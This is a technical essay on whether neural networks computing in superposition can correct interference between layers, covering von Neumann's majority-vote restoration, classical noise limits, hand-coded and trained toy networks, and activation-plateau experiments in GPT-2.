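The theorem assumes that erasure is exact. It also assumes that the circuit and its input are fixed before the random directions are drawn, so it does not cover inputs chosen with knowledge of the network.

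The width counts only the stream, which carries values between layers. In the example with 100 layers, the stream has 29,000 dimensions, but computing the values takes 100 million threshold units, one for each gate. The networks of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit have to correct errors on neurons that many gates share, and the composition theorem does not establish how many neurons or layers that takes.

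## Does the theory of computing with unreliable parts apply?

Engineers learned to build reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail by restoring damaged signals at regular intervals, and this idea carries over to computation in superposition. The classical limits on noise and redundancy do not carry over, because they assume that parts fail at random, whereas the input and the weights completely determine interference.

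### Restoring signals by majority vote

The classical problem comes from John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. In his model, each logic gate outputs the wrong bit with a fixed probability q, independently of the other gates and of the past. A circuit can therefore never be more reliable than its last gate, and reliability falls further in long computations. If t gates in a row copy a bit, the result is correct with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2q)^t/2. For q = 0.5%, this is 68% after 100 copies and barely above 50% after 500.

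Von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit, and each gate with N gates working in parallel. A bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, as 0 if at most 7% do, and as a failure otherwise.

An AND of two bundles can roughly double the share of wrong wires. Von Neumann therefore put a restoring stage after each computing stage. It consists of N majority gates, each of which takes three wires and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. If a share α of the wires is wrong and their positions are random, the share after a vote by perfect gates is

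3α² − 2α³.

One example is a chain of ANDs whose correct outputs are all 1. The two bundles entering each AND have the same share of wrong wires, which starts at 5%. Every gate, including the majority gates, fails with probability 0.5%.

| AND | Wrong wires without restoration | Wrong wires after the AND, with restoration | Wrong wires after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 7.0% | 1.9% |
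| 3 | 35% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 58% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

With restoration, the share of wrong wires settles at about 0.6%, just above the failure rate of a single gate.

These shares are averages, but in large bundles the actual share is rarely far from the average. For NAND gates (an AND followed by a NOT) with q = 0.5%, von Neumann's formula gives a failure probability per operation of about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle, 6 in a million with 5,000 and 3 in ten billion with 10,000. With N wires per bundle, the circuit needs 3N gates for each original gate. If q is above 1.07%, this design fails at any bundle size.

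The wires carrying errors must also stay in random positions. When a majority gate makes a mistake, the next stage splits its output into three wires that all carry the error. If all three met at one gate, that gate would pass the error on. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires before each vote, much as Linsefors and Bushnaq reshuffle their circuits at every layer.

### Limits on noise and redundancy

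A three-input majority vote makes errors more frequent if the voting gate itself fails with a probability of 1/6 or more. For formulas, which are circuits where each gate feeds only one other gate, no design with three-input gates can tolerate a failure probability above 1/6. Evans and Pippenger found in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (1998) that the exact limit for formulas of two-input NAND gates is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%.

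*Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) derives a limit for circuits in general by tracking how much information about each input reaches the output. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) sets out the argument. A noisy gate's output carries at most (1 − 2q)² of the information about an input that the correct output would carry, so a path of d gates preserves at most (1 − 2q)^(2d) of that information.

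A circuit can make up for this loss by sending an input along many paths, but with k inputs per gate, at most k^d paths of length d can reach the output. If k(1 − 2q)² is 1 or less, there are too few paths to offset the loss, and the circuit cannot reliably compute a function that depends on many inputs. Reliable computation therefore requires

q < (1 − 1/√k)/2,

which is about 15% for two-input gates and 21% for three-input gates. Below this limit, noise still adds depth. With three-input gates and q = 5%, the minimum depth for a function of many inputs is about 24% greater than without noise.

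Noise also increases the number of gates a circuit needs. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) credits earlier work with showing that increasing the number of gates by a logarithmic factor is always enough and sometimes necessary. He proved that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

One function that needs the logarithmic factor is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this again because they believed the original proof contained errors. Gács and Gál (1994), in *Lower bounds for the complexity of reliable Boolean circuits with noisy gates*, extended the result to any function that has an input where flipping any one of n bits changes the output. Such a function needs at least on the order of n log n noisy gates.

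A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Faults in all r gates that read an input bit can have the same effect as a change in that bit. This happens with probability about q^r, where q is the probability that a gate fails. With a million input bits and q = 0.5%, it happens to about 25 bits if two gates read each one, but to only about 0.1 bits on average if three do. The number of gates that must read each bit therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of bits.

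### Neurons that fail at random

*Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to neurons with two kinds of fault. Each connection fails with probability p, delivering zero, and each neuron's output has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

If the only errors are failed connections, von Neumann's scheme can be adapted by taking the median of three values instead of a majority vote. This works when the failure probability p is below about 3.7%. Normally distributed noise is harder to remove because averaging N copies only divides it by √N, so making the noise ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many copies.

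They therefore use a code modelled on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. The code represents a number by its remainders after division by several different spacings. For example, with spacings of 3, 5, 7 and 11, the number 7 has the remainders 1, 2, 0 and 7. If only the numbers 0 to 9 are allowed, no two share more than one remainder. If one remainder is wrong, the correct number still matches the other three, while any other number matches at most two.

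In the network, the remainders are continuous and each is slightly noisy. A decoding layer measures how well each allowed number agrees with all the remainders and selects the best match. The next layer computes the desired function of this number and encodes the result again. The neurons that do this are noisy too, but the required number of spacings grows only with the logarithm of the desired reliability. The method can restore only values from a fixed list, not arbitrary continuous values.

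In simulations of a NAND gate with 10 spacings and 3,000 copies of each remainder, Zlokapa and colleagues estimate thresholds of about σ = 1.4 and p = 0.7. They count the gate as reliable enough if it fails less than 8.9% of the time, the limit of Evans and Pippenger. In biological neurons, σ and p are both about 0.5, which is below both thresholds. These high thresholds depend on the noise being independent between copies, because averaging 3,000 copies then makes the noise about 55 times smaller. If the noise in every pair of copies had a correlation of 0.01, averaging would make it only 10 times smaller.

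Noise can stay bounded in trained networks even without such a code. In *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021) studied fully connected networks of noisy neurons, with analogue hardware in mind. They found that noise accumulation is generally bounded, so adding layers does not lower the signal-to-noise ratio below a certain level. Noise stops accumulating entirely if the neurons' activation functions have a slope below 1, meaning that a small change in a neuron's input causes a smaller change in its output.

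This condition is not enough to control interference. A ReLU's slope never exceeds 1, but in the earlier example with 25,000 circuits, the weights of the circuits sharing each neuron still make the error grow. A lower slope would shrink the signal along with the error, and if the next layer's weights scaled the signal back up, they would scale up the error too. The rounding staircase avoids this because it is flat around the correct values and steep only between them.

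### How interference differs from random faults

Voting relies on copies making different mistakes. In a network with fixed weights, the same input always produces the same interference, so identical copies make the same mistakes and voting can't correct them.

Three copies of width D with separately drawn feature directions have different interference, but together they are a network of width 3D. Averaging their read-offs reduces the typical interference by a factor of √3, as in any network of that width. Taking a majority vote uses the extra width less efficiently. With D = 10,000 and 400 active features, one copy wrongly reads an absent feature as present about 0.6% of the time. A majority vote among three copies reduces this to about 1 in 9,000, while averaging reduces it to about 1 in 130,000.

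Interference also causes related errors in different parts of the network, because gates that use the same feature share the error in reading it. Li and colleagues show that their two error criteria would require the same width, to a first approximation, if no two gates shared a feature.

In the single layer of ANDs, clustered errors make an error-free result easier to reach, but they make voting less effective. Suppose each input to a perfect three-input majority gate is wrong 1% of the time. The output is wrong 0.03% of the time if the errors are independent, but at least 0.1% of the time if a tenth of each input's errors affect all three inputs at once.

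The most important difference is that interference in superposition comes from the other computations. An extra copy of a gate does not disturb the existing gates in a classical circuit, but in superposition it takes up neurons that other circuits use. Raising the redundancy S from 10 to 16 in the example with 25,000 circuits would therefore leave the typical overlap error unchanged. The error from independent random noise on each neuron would fall by about 20%, as the classical theory predicts.

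### Which results carry over

Von Neumann knew that a constant, independent failure rate was unrealistic. He mentioned a more general model in which faults can depend on each other and on the state of the circuit, as long as no gate fails with probability above q in any state. Even this model excludes interference, because once the weights and the input are fixed, each neuron is either wrong or right, so its probability of failure is 1 or 0.

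The classical noise limits therefore do not apply to interference, and some are clearly false for it. For example, a noisy circuit is never more reliable than its last gate, but Adler and Shavit can redraw a layer's weights until it makes no mistakes on any pair of active inputs. Evans and Schulman's limit depends on noise destroying information. Interference destroys none as long as different inputs produce different activation vectors, so a later layer could in principle calculate the interference and subtract it, though doing this with few neurons is difficult. Even if the limit did apply, it would still permit a neuron with 10,000 inputs to fail up to 49.5% of the time.

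The redundancy bounds need new proofs too. The width in Li and colleagues' composition theorem is of order K log Q, and the logarithm appears for much the same reason as in the classical bounds. With Q steps, each step has to fail with a probability well below 1/Q. But the failure probabilities now come from the random choice of feature directions, so each construction needs its own calculation. The classical proof that n log n gates are necessary assumes new random faults, so it doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights.

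The need for a margin carries over without a new proof. If a disturbance is within a rounding layer's tolerance, the layer removes it, whatever its cause and however strongly it correlates with other errors. Outside the tolerance, restoration does little or increases the error. Even with perfect gates, von Neumann's vote only reduces the share of wrong wires from 45% to 43%.

Frequent restoration matters for the same reason. In the chain of ANDs, a vote after every AND lowers the share of wrong wires from 5% to about 0.6%. With a vote only after every second AND, the share rises to 10% after the first vote and 30% after the second. Hänni and colleagues likewise put a rounding layer after every AND layer.

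The theory applies less to stored values. Gács (1986) notes that information in an unreliable machine decays even in storage, so the machine has to actively maintain it. A residual stream with fixed weights, however, can carry a value through any number of layers without loss. The value needs protection only when a layer computes with it or writes something new that overlaps with it.

Von Neumann also warned that restoring every signal to the same level destroys information, because a system with only one stable state cannot store anything. Noise suppression does return many neurons to a single level, zero, but this is harmless because it happens only in inactive circuits, which hold no information.

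## What happens in small networks built by hand or trained?

In a hand-coded network whose circuits had to share neurons, noise overwhelmed the average circuit's signal after three or four layers. Most training experiments have used a single layer, which has no earlier error to correct. Networks trained with added noise learned some protection against it. But no published network appears to have learned to compute in superposition over several layers, so whether training produces error correction between layers remains untested.

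### A hand-coded network of rotations

*Rotations in superposition* tests the 2025 construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own random angle, five times. Two of the circuit's four neurons carry the vector, and the other two carry the on-indicator, which marks the circuit as active.

The network has a width of D = 1,000 and contains T = 557 circuits. Together, the circuits have 2,228 neurons, a little more than twice as many as the network. The redundancy is S = 6, so each circuit neuron has copies on six of the 250 neurons in its block. The prime-number procedure can place at most 557 circuits at this redundancy.

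The researchers ran the network with each circuit active alone and with 55,700 random combinations of two or three active circuits. They measured each circuit's error as the distance between its read-off vector and the correct one. Always guessing the zero vector would give an error of 1, so a circuit with a larger error is useless.

The average error stayed below 1 for the first four rotations with one active circuit, and for the first three rotations with up to three active circuits. Some circuits failed much sooner. With one active circuit, the errors of all 557 circuits stayed below 1 for two rotations, but with two active circuits they did so for only one rotation. With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some input.

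The prediction for the mean squared error of an active circuit at layer l is

(l − 1)Tq²(9z − 8) + 9lq(z − 1), with q = w/D − 1/(ST).

Here q is the mean squared overlap between two circuits, about 0.0037 in this network. The first term is the noise that returns from inactive circuits, and the second is the direct overlap with other active circuits. The 9 is the squared size of what an active circuit sends to the two neurons for its vector. The rotated vector contributes 1, and the on-indicator contributes 8 because it enters both neurons with a weight of 2. The on-indicator is meant to keep noise out, but it therefore causes most of the noise from another active circuit.

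For the sizes in the test, the formula gives these mean squared errors:

| Active circuits | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 | Rotation 4 | Rotation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

According to the formula, the average circuit should survive all five rotations in every case. With one active circuit, the prediction is good for the first rotation, but by the fifth, the measured error is at least 1, more than 30 times the predicted value.

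### How inactive circuits switch on

The errors exceed what the formula predicts because of the chain reaction described earlier, in which noise switches on neurons that no active circuit uses. The researchers call this a "seizure" and think it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits and then spreads.

The sizes of the network suggest why. The two-ReLU step resets a false indicator to zero only if it is below 0.25. An inactive circuit's false indicator is 1/6 if it shares a neuron with one active circuit, which is small enough to be reset, but 1/3 if it shares neurons with two. When two circuits are active, about ten of the other 555 share neurons with both on a typical input.

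If nothing were added to a false indicator of 1/3, the step would reduce it to 1/6 in the next layer and to zero in the one after. But each network neuron serves about 13 circuits and adds up their false values. The earlier estimate, √(SzTw²/D²), puts the noise on a neuron at about 0.23 with one active circuit, 0.33 with two and 0.40 with three. If the noise is normally distributed, it exceeds 0.25 in about 14%, 22% and 27% of the indicator neurons that should stay closed. This can begin at the second layer, even though the typical error in the read-off of an inactive circuit's indicator is only 0.06 to 0.11 there.

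A false indicator then lets noise into the vector. A vector neuron in an inactive circuit normally stays at zero unless its false input exceeds 1, but if the circuit's indicator has risen to 0.3, an input of 0.4 is enough to activate the neuron. The neuron passes this noise to every circuit that uses it, including active ones.

The order in which the errors appeared fits this account. The indicators of inactive circuits deviated from the predictions at particularly early layers. The indicators of active circuits stayed exact in the early layers, as predicted, and became noisy only after errors elsewhere had grown large.

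The failure does not refute the theory for large networks. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers says the theory works when T(w/D)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. At D = 1,000 and w = 4, this limit allows fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit without sharing neurons. At D = 10,000, it would allow almost 25,000, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. But the limit probably also depends on the number of active circuits. The earlier example with 25,000 circuits is at this limit, and its neurons already collect too much noise when five circuits are active.

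The researchers also tried a design made specifically for rotations. Its errors were smaller by a constant factor but otherwise similar. They think extra layers for cleaning up errors could keep the circuits working for many more layers, but they are much less optimistic about fitting in many more independent circuits.

### Could better indicators prevent the failure?

A commenter on *rotations in superposition* argued that the main difficulty is reliably determining which circuits should be active. He proposed giving each circuit several on-indicators and applying the two-ReLU step to their average.

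One of the researchers replied that the network already does something similar, since each indicator has six copies. With more copies, the procedure for placing circuits would run out of suitable prime numbers and break the rule that two circuits share at most one neuron per block. A cleverer procedure might help a little, and the problem should be less severe in wider networks.

Counting pairs of neurons shows that S cannot exceed 11 at this size, even with a perfect procedure. Having 11 copies would protect against unlucky overlaps, because a circuit that overlaps with two active ones would have a false indicator of only 0.18. However, each neuron would serve more circuits, which would raise the combined noise in that neuron by about 35%.

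The commenter then clarified that he meant using a larger share of each circuit's own neurons for indicators. The researcher agreed that this might be worthwhile but doubted that it would make the noise more independent. It would not in the tested network, where a circuit occupies the same positions in every block, so a second indicator would collide with the same circuits and receive the same noise.

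Separate positions for the second indicator would solve this, but the extra neurons would add noise. Averaging two independent indicators halves the mean square noise on a neuron, while that noise also grows with the square of the circuit's width. The typical noise would rise by about 6% for a rotation circuit, whose width would grow from 4 to 6, and fall by about 22% for a circuit that grew from 20 to 22 neurons. The commenter acknowledged that the idea makes little sense for circuits as small as the rotations.

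He also proposed identifying the active circuits early, before noise builds up, and copying this information forward. He first suggested using one extra neuron per circuit, which the researcher rejected because a network in superposition has no spare neurons. Storing the indicators in superposition and copying them would avoid the need for a neuron per circuit, but it works only if the same circuits stay active throughout.

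The researcher considers this assumption unrealistic, but the commenter replied that the early list does not have to be exact. Wrongly keeping a few circuits on the list does little harm if the network can rule out most of the others. He argued that a language model can summarise much of the preceding text after its first attention layer, which would be enough to rule out many circuits. Neither tested this.

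### Adding noise during training

The rotation network shows what one set of hand-coded weights can do. Training might find a better design, but only if the training objective rewards handling noise.

Linsefors provided such a reason by adding noise to the inputs in the one-layer experiments mentioned earlier. The circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added this noise.

To see why noise could have this effect, suppose 100 inputs each have independent noise of size 0.1. A neuron that reads all of them with a weight of 1 collects noise of size 1, as large as the signal from one active input. A neuron that reads only ten collects about 0.3, which a threshold can block much more easily.

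Linsefors took the result as a sign that multilayer perceptrons have no completely different way of filtering this noise. But she described the evidence as very preliminary and the experiments as work in progress. She reported them in a footnote without giving the network sizes, the noise level or a measure of sparsity, so it is hard to judge how strong the effect was.

She also warned that squared error (L2) loss was probably the wrong choice, because it allows a network to place two circuits on the same neurons. But she argued that the network would still need to avoid amplifying noise, so the result remains weak evidence for sparse connections.

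Added noise is also an imperfect substitute for an earlier layer because training doesn't change the noise. A deep network, however, could learn to reduce interference by changing how the earlier layer represents its outputs.

The idea of training with noise is much older. *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (Judd and Munro, 1992) trained small networks whose hidden neurons randomly misfired, sending their values with the wrong sign. One of several inputs was active at a time, and the network had to switch on the matching output. Networks trained with more frequent faults performed better when tested with faults.

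The hidden representations of different inputs also moved further apart, which is how error-correcting codes tolerate faults. A single fault can turn one representation into another if they differ in only one neuron, but if they differ in five, the correct one is still the closest after two faults. Judd and Munro measured these distances in networks with 16 inputs and 30 hidden neurons, averaging over 100 networks for each fault rate. Both the average and the smallest distance grew with the fault rate until that rate approached 50%. At fault rates above 25%, the smallest distance was within the theoretical bounds for a code of that size.

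In one experiment, a network learned to correct errors in a separate layer. It had four inputs and six unreliable hidden neurons, with at most one fault among the first three and at most one among the last three. It learned to store three copies of one bit in each group of three neurons, giving the four inputs the codes 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. A majority vote in each group could recover the input.

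Decoding this code requires more than one layer of threshold units. The unit for 000000 should stay on after one fault in each half, as in 100100, but should be off for 110000, which is 111000 with one fault. There are nine patterns of the first kind and six of the second. In both groups, each neuron is on in a third of the patterns, so any weighted sum has the same average over both groups, and no threshold can separate them. When Judd and Munro added a layer of two reliable neurons before the output, the network learned both the code and how to decode it.

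This shows that ordinary training can produce redundancy and a step that removes errors. But the faults were random, and none of these networks had to compute with superposed features. Each had more unreliable neurons than inputs, and only one input was active at a time. Adding redundancy did not create interference between features in these networks, but it would in superposition.

### What one layer learns from clean inputs

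Without noise, training can produce very different circuits. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained a layer of 1,000 neurons on the universal AND with 100 inputs, three of which were active. A linear readout had to recover the AND of each of the 4,950 input pairs from these neurons. The network learned a dense solution in which every neuron contributed to every output.

Each neuron's input weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, in a seemingly random pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active input, their outputs are:

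| Active inputs in the pair | Both weights positive | Only first weight positive | Only second weight positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout averages each group, adds the first and last columns, subtracts the two middle ones and multiplies the result by 4. This gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. A third active input shifts each neuron by 0.1 or −0.25. If both inputs of the pair are also active, the readout averages 1.05 over all the neurons, so this circuit tolerates one additional input well.

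The network used the same design at almost every width, even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas's explanation is that averaging over more neurons reduces the error, and that training used weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours spreading a computation over many small ones.

On the first reason, he estimates that the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues when s grows more slowly than √D/(log m)². For the trained network, this expression is only about 1.5 with natural logarithms, while s was 3. The estimate omits constants, so it does not settle which design is better at this size. The sparse construction would not be sparse here, because its formula would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

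The binary weights may not matter much. Newgas froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and found a similar pattern of readout weights. Learned binary weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. These results agree with the theorem that random weights are enough to make all pairwise ANDs readable.

The experiment cannot test correction across layers, because each input arrived on its own line without interference and no further nonlinear layer had to use the outputs. If each input had an independent error of √(s/D), or about 0.055, a neuron in the dense circuit would collect noise of about 0.08, almost as large as its positive weights. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the noise would be about 0.8, so this circuit could not be repeated unchanged in a deeper and larger network.

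A low average loss would not guarantee that a second layer could use the results either. If one in 1,000 ANDs were wrong, about five of the 4,950 would be wrong on each input. Li and colleagues give an extreme theoretical example in which the expected share of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹, yet the layer makes a mistake on most inputs. They therefore ask that anyone making a claim about a learned layer specify which standard of accuracy the layer meets.

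Trained networks can also avoid superposition for part of a task. *Computation in superposition* compares a trained network with a hand-built one in an experiment on pairs of names. Some of the trained neurons used the expected superposed mechanism, while others used a strategy without superposition. In its purest form, this strategy needs only two neurons to memorise any number of name pairs. A network that performs more tasks than it has neurons may therefore not be computing in superposition at all.

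### Models that compute more functions than they have neurons

The same question arose about a network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026), Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues traced the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets.

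Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim removed this mixing in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. When trained on the squared error, the network learned only half of the 100 functions. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why the exponent matters. The squared error is 1/3 whether the network ignores one feature or arranges all three in a triangle. With the fourth power, the loss from ignoring a feature is still 1/3, because the network makes an error of 1 on a third of the inputs. The triangle makes three errors of 1/3 on every input, so its loss is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or 1/27. The L2 loss could therefore have hidden a network's ability to use superposition in experiments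 like Linsefors's.

In the trained network, each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. To check that the choice of neurons identified the function, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one function onto the neurons of another, and the second function then had the largest output in every case. The outputs were close to a linear reading of the neurons, which a further layer could use.

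The network responded to interference by making all its outputs too small rather than by correcting the interference. When the input was positive, the outputs were about 81% of their correct size. This also shrank the false outputs of inactive functions, which far outnumber the active ones. Five such layers in a row would reduce a signal to about 35% of its original size. Later weights could scale the signal back up, but they would scale up the false outputs by the same factor.

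Some variants stored the inputs themselves in superposition, which is closer to the conditions of a later layer. With 1,000 inputs in 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, the network still spread its error quite evenly over all the functions. With 100 inputs in 50 dimensions, the error was less evenly spread, so the signs of superposition were weaker. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the spread of the errors in these variants and did not establish how the networks worked.

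They also describe a similar network from *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 post by Gibson. It had to output a fixed value for every active input, whatever the input's size, and it too learned a binary code. Turning many input sizes into one output value resembles rounding, but the training target directly required this, so the experiment does not show that a network would learn to restore values because a later layer needs them.

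### The missing test with several layers

All these trained models of computation in superposition have only one nonlinear layer. There appears to be no trained toy model from 2025 or 2026 that demonstrably computes in superposition over two or more nonlinear layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* includes a toy model with representations spread across layers, but uses it to test a method for separating a network's mechanisms. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim listed as open questions whether superposition arises with several layers and whether anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues appears.

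A suitable experiment would need a second nonlinear layer that has to use many of the first layer's results, and neither layer should have enough neurons to give each function its own. The task should not allow the shortcuts that made earlier models hard to interpret, and the loss should penalise the network for ignoring a function.

Good performance alone would not show that the network corrects errors, because it might keep the interference small from the start. Researchers would have to disturb the values between the layers and measure what remains after the second layer. If the second layer removed small disturbances but let larger ones through, it would behave like a threshold. If it reduced all disturbances and the signal by the same factor, it would not be correcting errors.

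## Do language models show signs of correcting interference?

Language models barely react to small disturbances of their activations, then change abruptly once a disturbance passes a certain size. Both a network that corrects interference and one that has only learned to treat similar texts alike would behave this way, and the experiments so far do not distinguish between them. Training can also leave harmful interference in place, as it did in one very small language model.

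The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each one. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds an output computed from that token's vector alone. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

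### What correction predicts

A restoring layer erases only disturbances within its tolerance. If a language model has such layers, then as researchers increase a disturbance to the residual stream at an early layer, the effect at a late layer should stay near zero at first and then rise steeply. In a network without thresholds, the effect would grow roughly in proportion to the disturbance.

The direction of the disturbance should matter too. Interference consists of small errors in many features, so correction should remove a disturbance spread over many features more easily than one concentrated on a single feature.

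Random directions in a D-dimensional space overlap by only about 1/√D, so a random disturbance must be about √D times as long as one along a feature's direction to change that feature's read-off by the same amount. In GPT-2 small, where D = 768, that is about 28 times as long. With 20,000 features, though, the most affected read-off changes by about 4.5 times the typical amount. If every feature had the same threshold, a random disturbance would therefore push the first feature across it at about six times (28/4.5) the length needed along a feature's own direction.

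### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested both predictions on GPT-2 small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They gave the model ten-token pieces of web text and disturbed the last token's vector just before the second of the twelve layers. In one version, they rotated the vector without changing its length. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the disturbance. This divergence is zero if the predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

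When the rotation started from a real activation vector, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°. When it started from an artificial vector, drawn at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the KL divergence rose immediately. Real activations therefore lie on activation plateaus, unlike the artificial ones. Hänni and colleagues call this result "weak evidence" for error correction.

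Part of the flatness comes from using KL divergence, which grows with the square of a small change. Even if a model responded in exact proportion to the angle, its curve would start flat, and the divergence at 10° would be only about 6% of its value at 40°. But this cannot explain the whole plateau, because the artificial vectors produced no such flat start under the same measure, and the plateau also appears in the ordinary distance between late activations.

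A rotation of 40° also changes a single feature's value less than the angle suggests. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that around 100 features are active at once. If these features have equal strength and lie nearly at right angles, each has a tenth of the vector's length. A 40° rotation in a random direction adds a perpendicular component of 0.64 times the vector's length. This changes a typical read-off by 0.64/√768, or about 0.023 of the vector's length, which is 23% of an active feature's value.

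By the same estimate, 100 active features already cause interference of √(100/768), or 36%, in a read-off. A model that works despite its ordinary interference should therefore withstand such a rotation, whether it erases errors or has margins wide enough to tolerate them. The estimate is rough because real feature directions are not random and because the disturbances in the experiment were biased towards the directions in which real activations vary most.

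*Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak et al., 2024) found that the plateaus in several models become sharper with more training and in larger models. Prompts with similar meanings tend to lie on the same plateau. The plateaus appear to be much larger than the regions in which no neuron switches on or off, so a single ReLU switching does not mark a plateau's edge.

### Similar texts need similar predictions

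In a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report, LawrenceC argued that a well-trained model would have plateaus even without superposition. For instance, when a multiple-choice question follows five worked examples, using different examples produces slightly different activations but leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that answers correctly cannot react strongly to such differences. An artificial activation does not correspond to any text, and training does not push the model to behave consistently around it.

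The same argument applies to the effect of direction. If later layers read information along particular directions, a disturbance along one of them changes that reading a lot, while a random disturbance changes each reading only slightly. This explanation requires features to have directions, but it doesn't require the model to have more features than dimensions.

Heimersheim agreed that the results do not show superposition, but replied that correct behaviour explains only why a model would benefit from plateaus, not how it produces them, and that some kind of error correction must still produce them. This reply is fair if "error correction" covers any mechanism that ignores small changes. It does not support the narrower claim that the mechanism exists to remove interference between features, because a classifier with one neuron per feature also has to ignore irrelevant differences between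 its inputs.

The finding that similar prompts share a plateau fits LawrenceC's explanation at least as well as it fits correction. The two are especially hard to distinguish in early layers, where the vector still depends heavily on the current token, which comes from a fixed vocabulary. A model that maps a disturbed vector back to the nearest familiar token would therefore produce a plateau without correcting any interference.

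### How the plateaus arise

Three simpler explanations concern the transformer's architecture. The first is the softmax. When one token already has nearly all the probability, its logit can change considerably with little effect on the prediction. Heimersheim and Mendel's measurements of late activations avoid this problem because they are taken before the softmax. Heimersheim and Mendel also disturbed activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second. At the second layer, directions towards other real activations had been more disruptive than random ones, but at the twelfth this difference disappeared. If converting activations into probabilities had caused the difference, it should have remained.

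Layer normalisation is another possible explanation, because it rescales the vector before each block reads it, which can hide changes in the vector's length. Rotating the vector without changing its length removes this effect at the first step, but the length can still change in later layers.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, tested layer normalisation directly in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They took two texts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved the early activation step by step from one to the other. At each step, they measured the output's distance from the two original outputs, |x − A| and |x − B|, and calculated

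|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|).

For some pairs, this ratio stayed near 0, jumped in the middle of the path and then stayed near 1. For others, it rose almost linearly. The researchers focused on the pairs with plateaus, so their results provide little evidence of how common plateaus are.

A version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation produced almost identical curves, so plateaus do not require it. It may still contribute to them in the standard model, however. Other researchers had made the modified version by removing layer normalisation from a trained model and then training the model further, and the MLPs could have taken over its role during that training.

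Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the plateaus gradually become flatter and the jump steeper as more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. Early layers contribute somewhat more to this than late ones. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks at their average along the path changed the curves little, but doing the same to the MLPs made the plateaus disappear.

The softmax in attention could also produce plateaus, so this result was not guaranteed. It agrees with the theory, in which neurons' thresholds remove noise, but an MLP that sorts inputs into categories would have the same effect.

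To explain the sharpening, Shinkle and Heimersheim measured how much a small change in each MLP's input changes its output. This sensitivity is low on the plateaus and peaks at the boundary between them. They propose that the sensitivities roughly multiply across layers, so that even modest peaks in the individual layers combine into a steep jump.

However, weak reactions in the MLPs do not remove a disturbance already in the residual stream. A plateau can still appear because the model's vectors grow. Suppose two activations are 50 units apart at an early layer and 500 units apart at a late one because the MLPs have added differences. Moving a quarter of the way from one to the other at the early layer adds a disturbance of 12.5 units. If the MLPs do not react to it, all 12.5 units remain at the late layer, but they make up only 2.5% of the distance between the endpoints.

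The curve would look flat even though no layer had corrected anything. Fixing the MLP outputs would then leave only the original disturbance, which grows evenly and so gives a straight line. Because the ratio compares late distances with each other and not with the size of the original disturbance, the experiment supports noise suppression more clearly than error correction.

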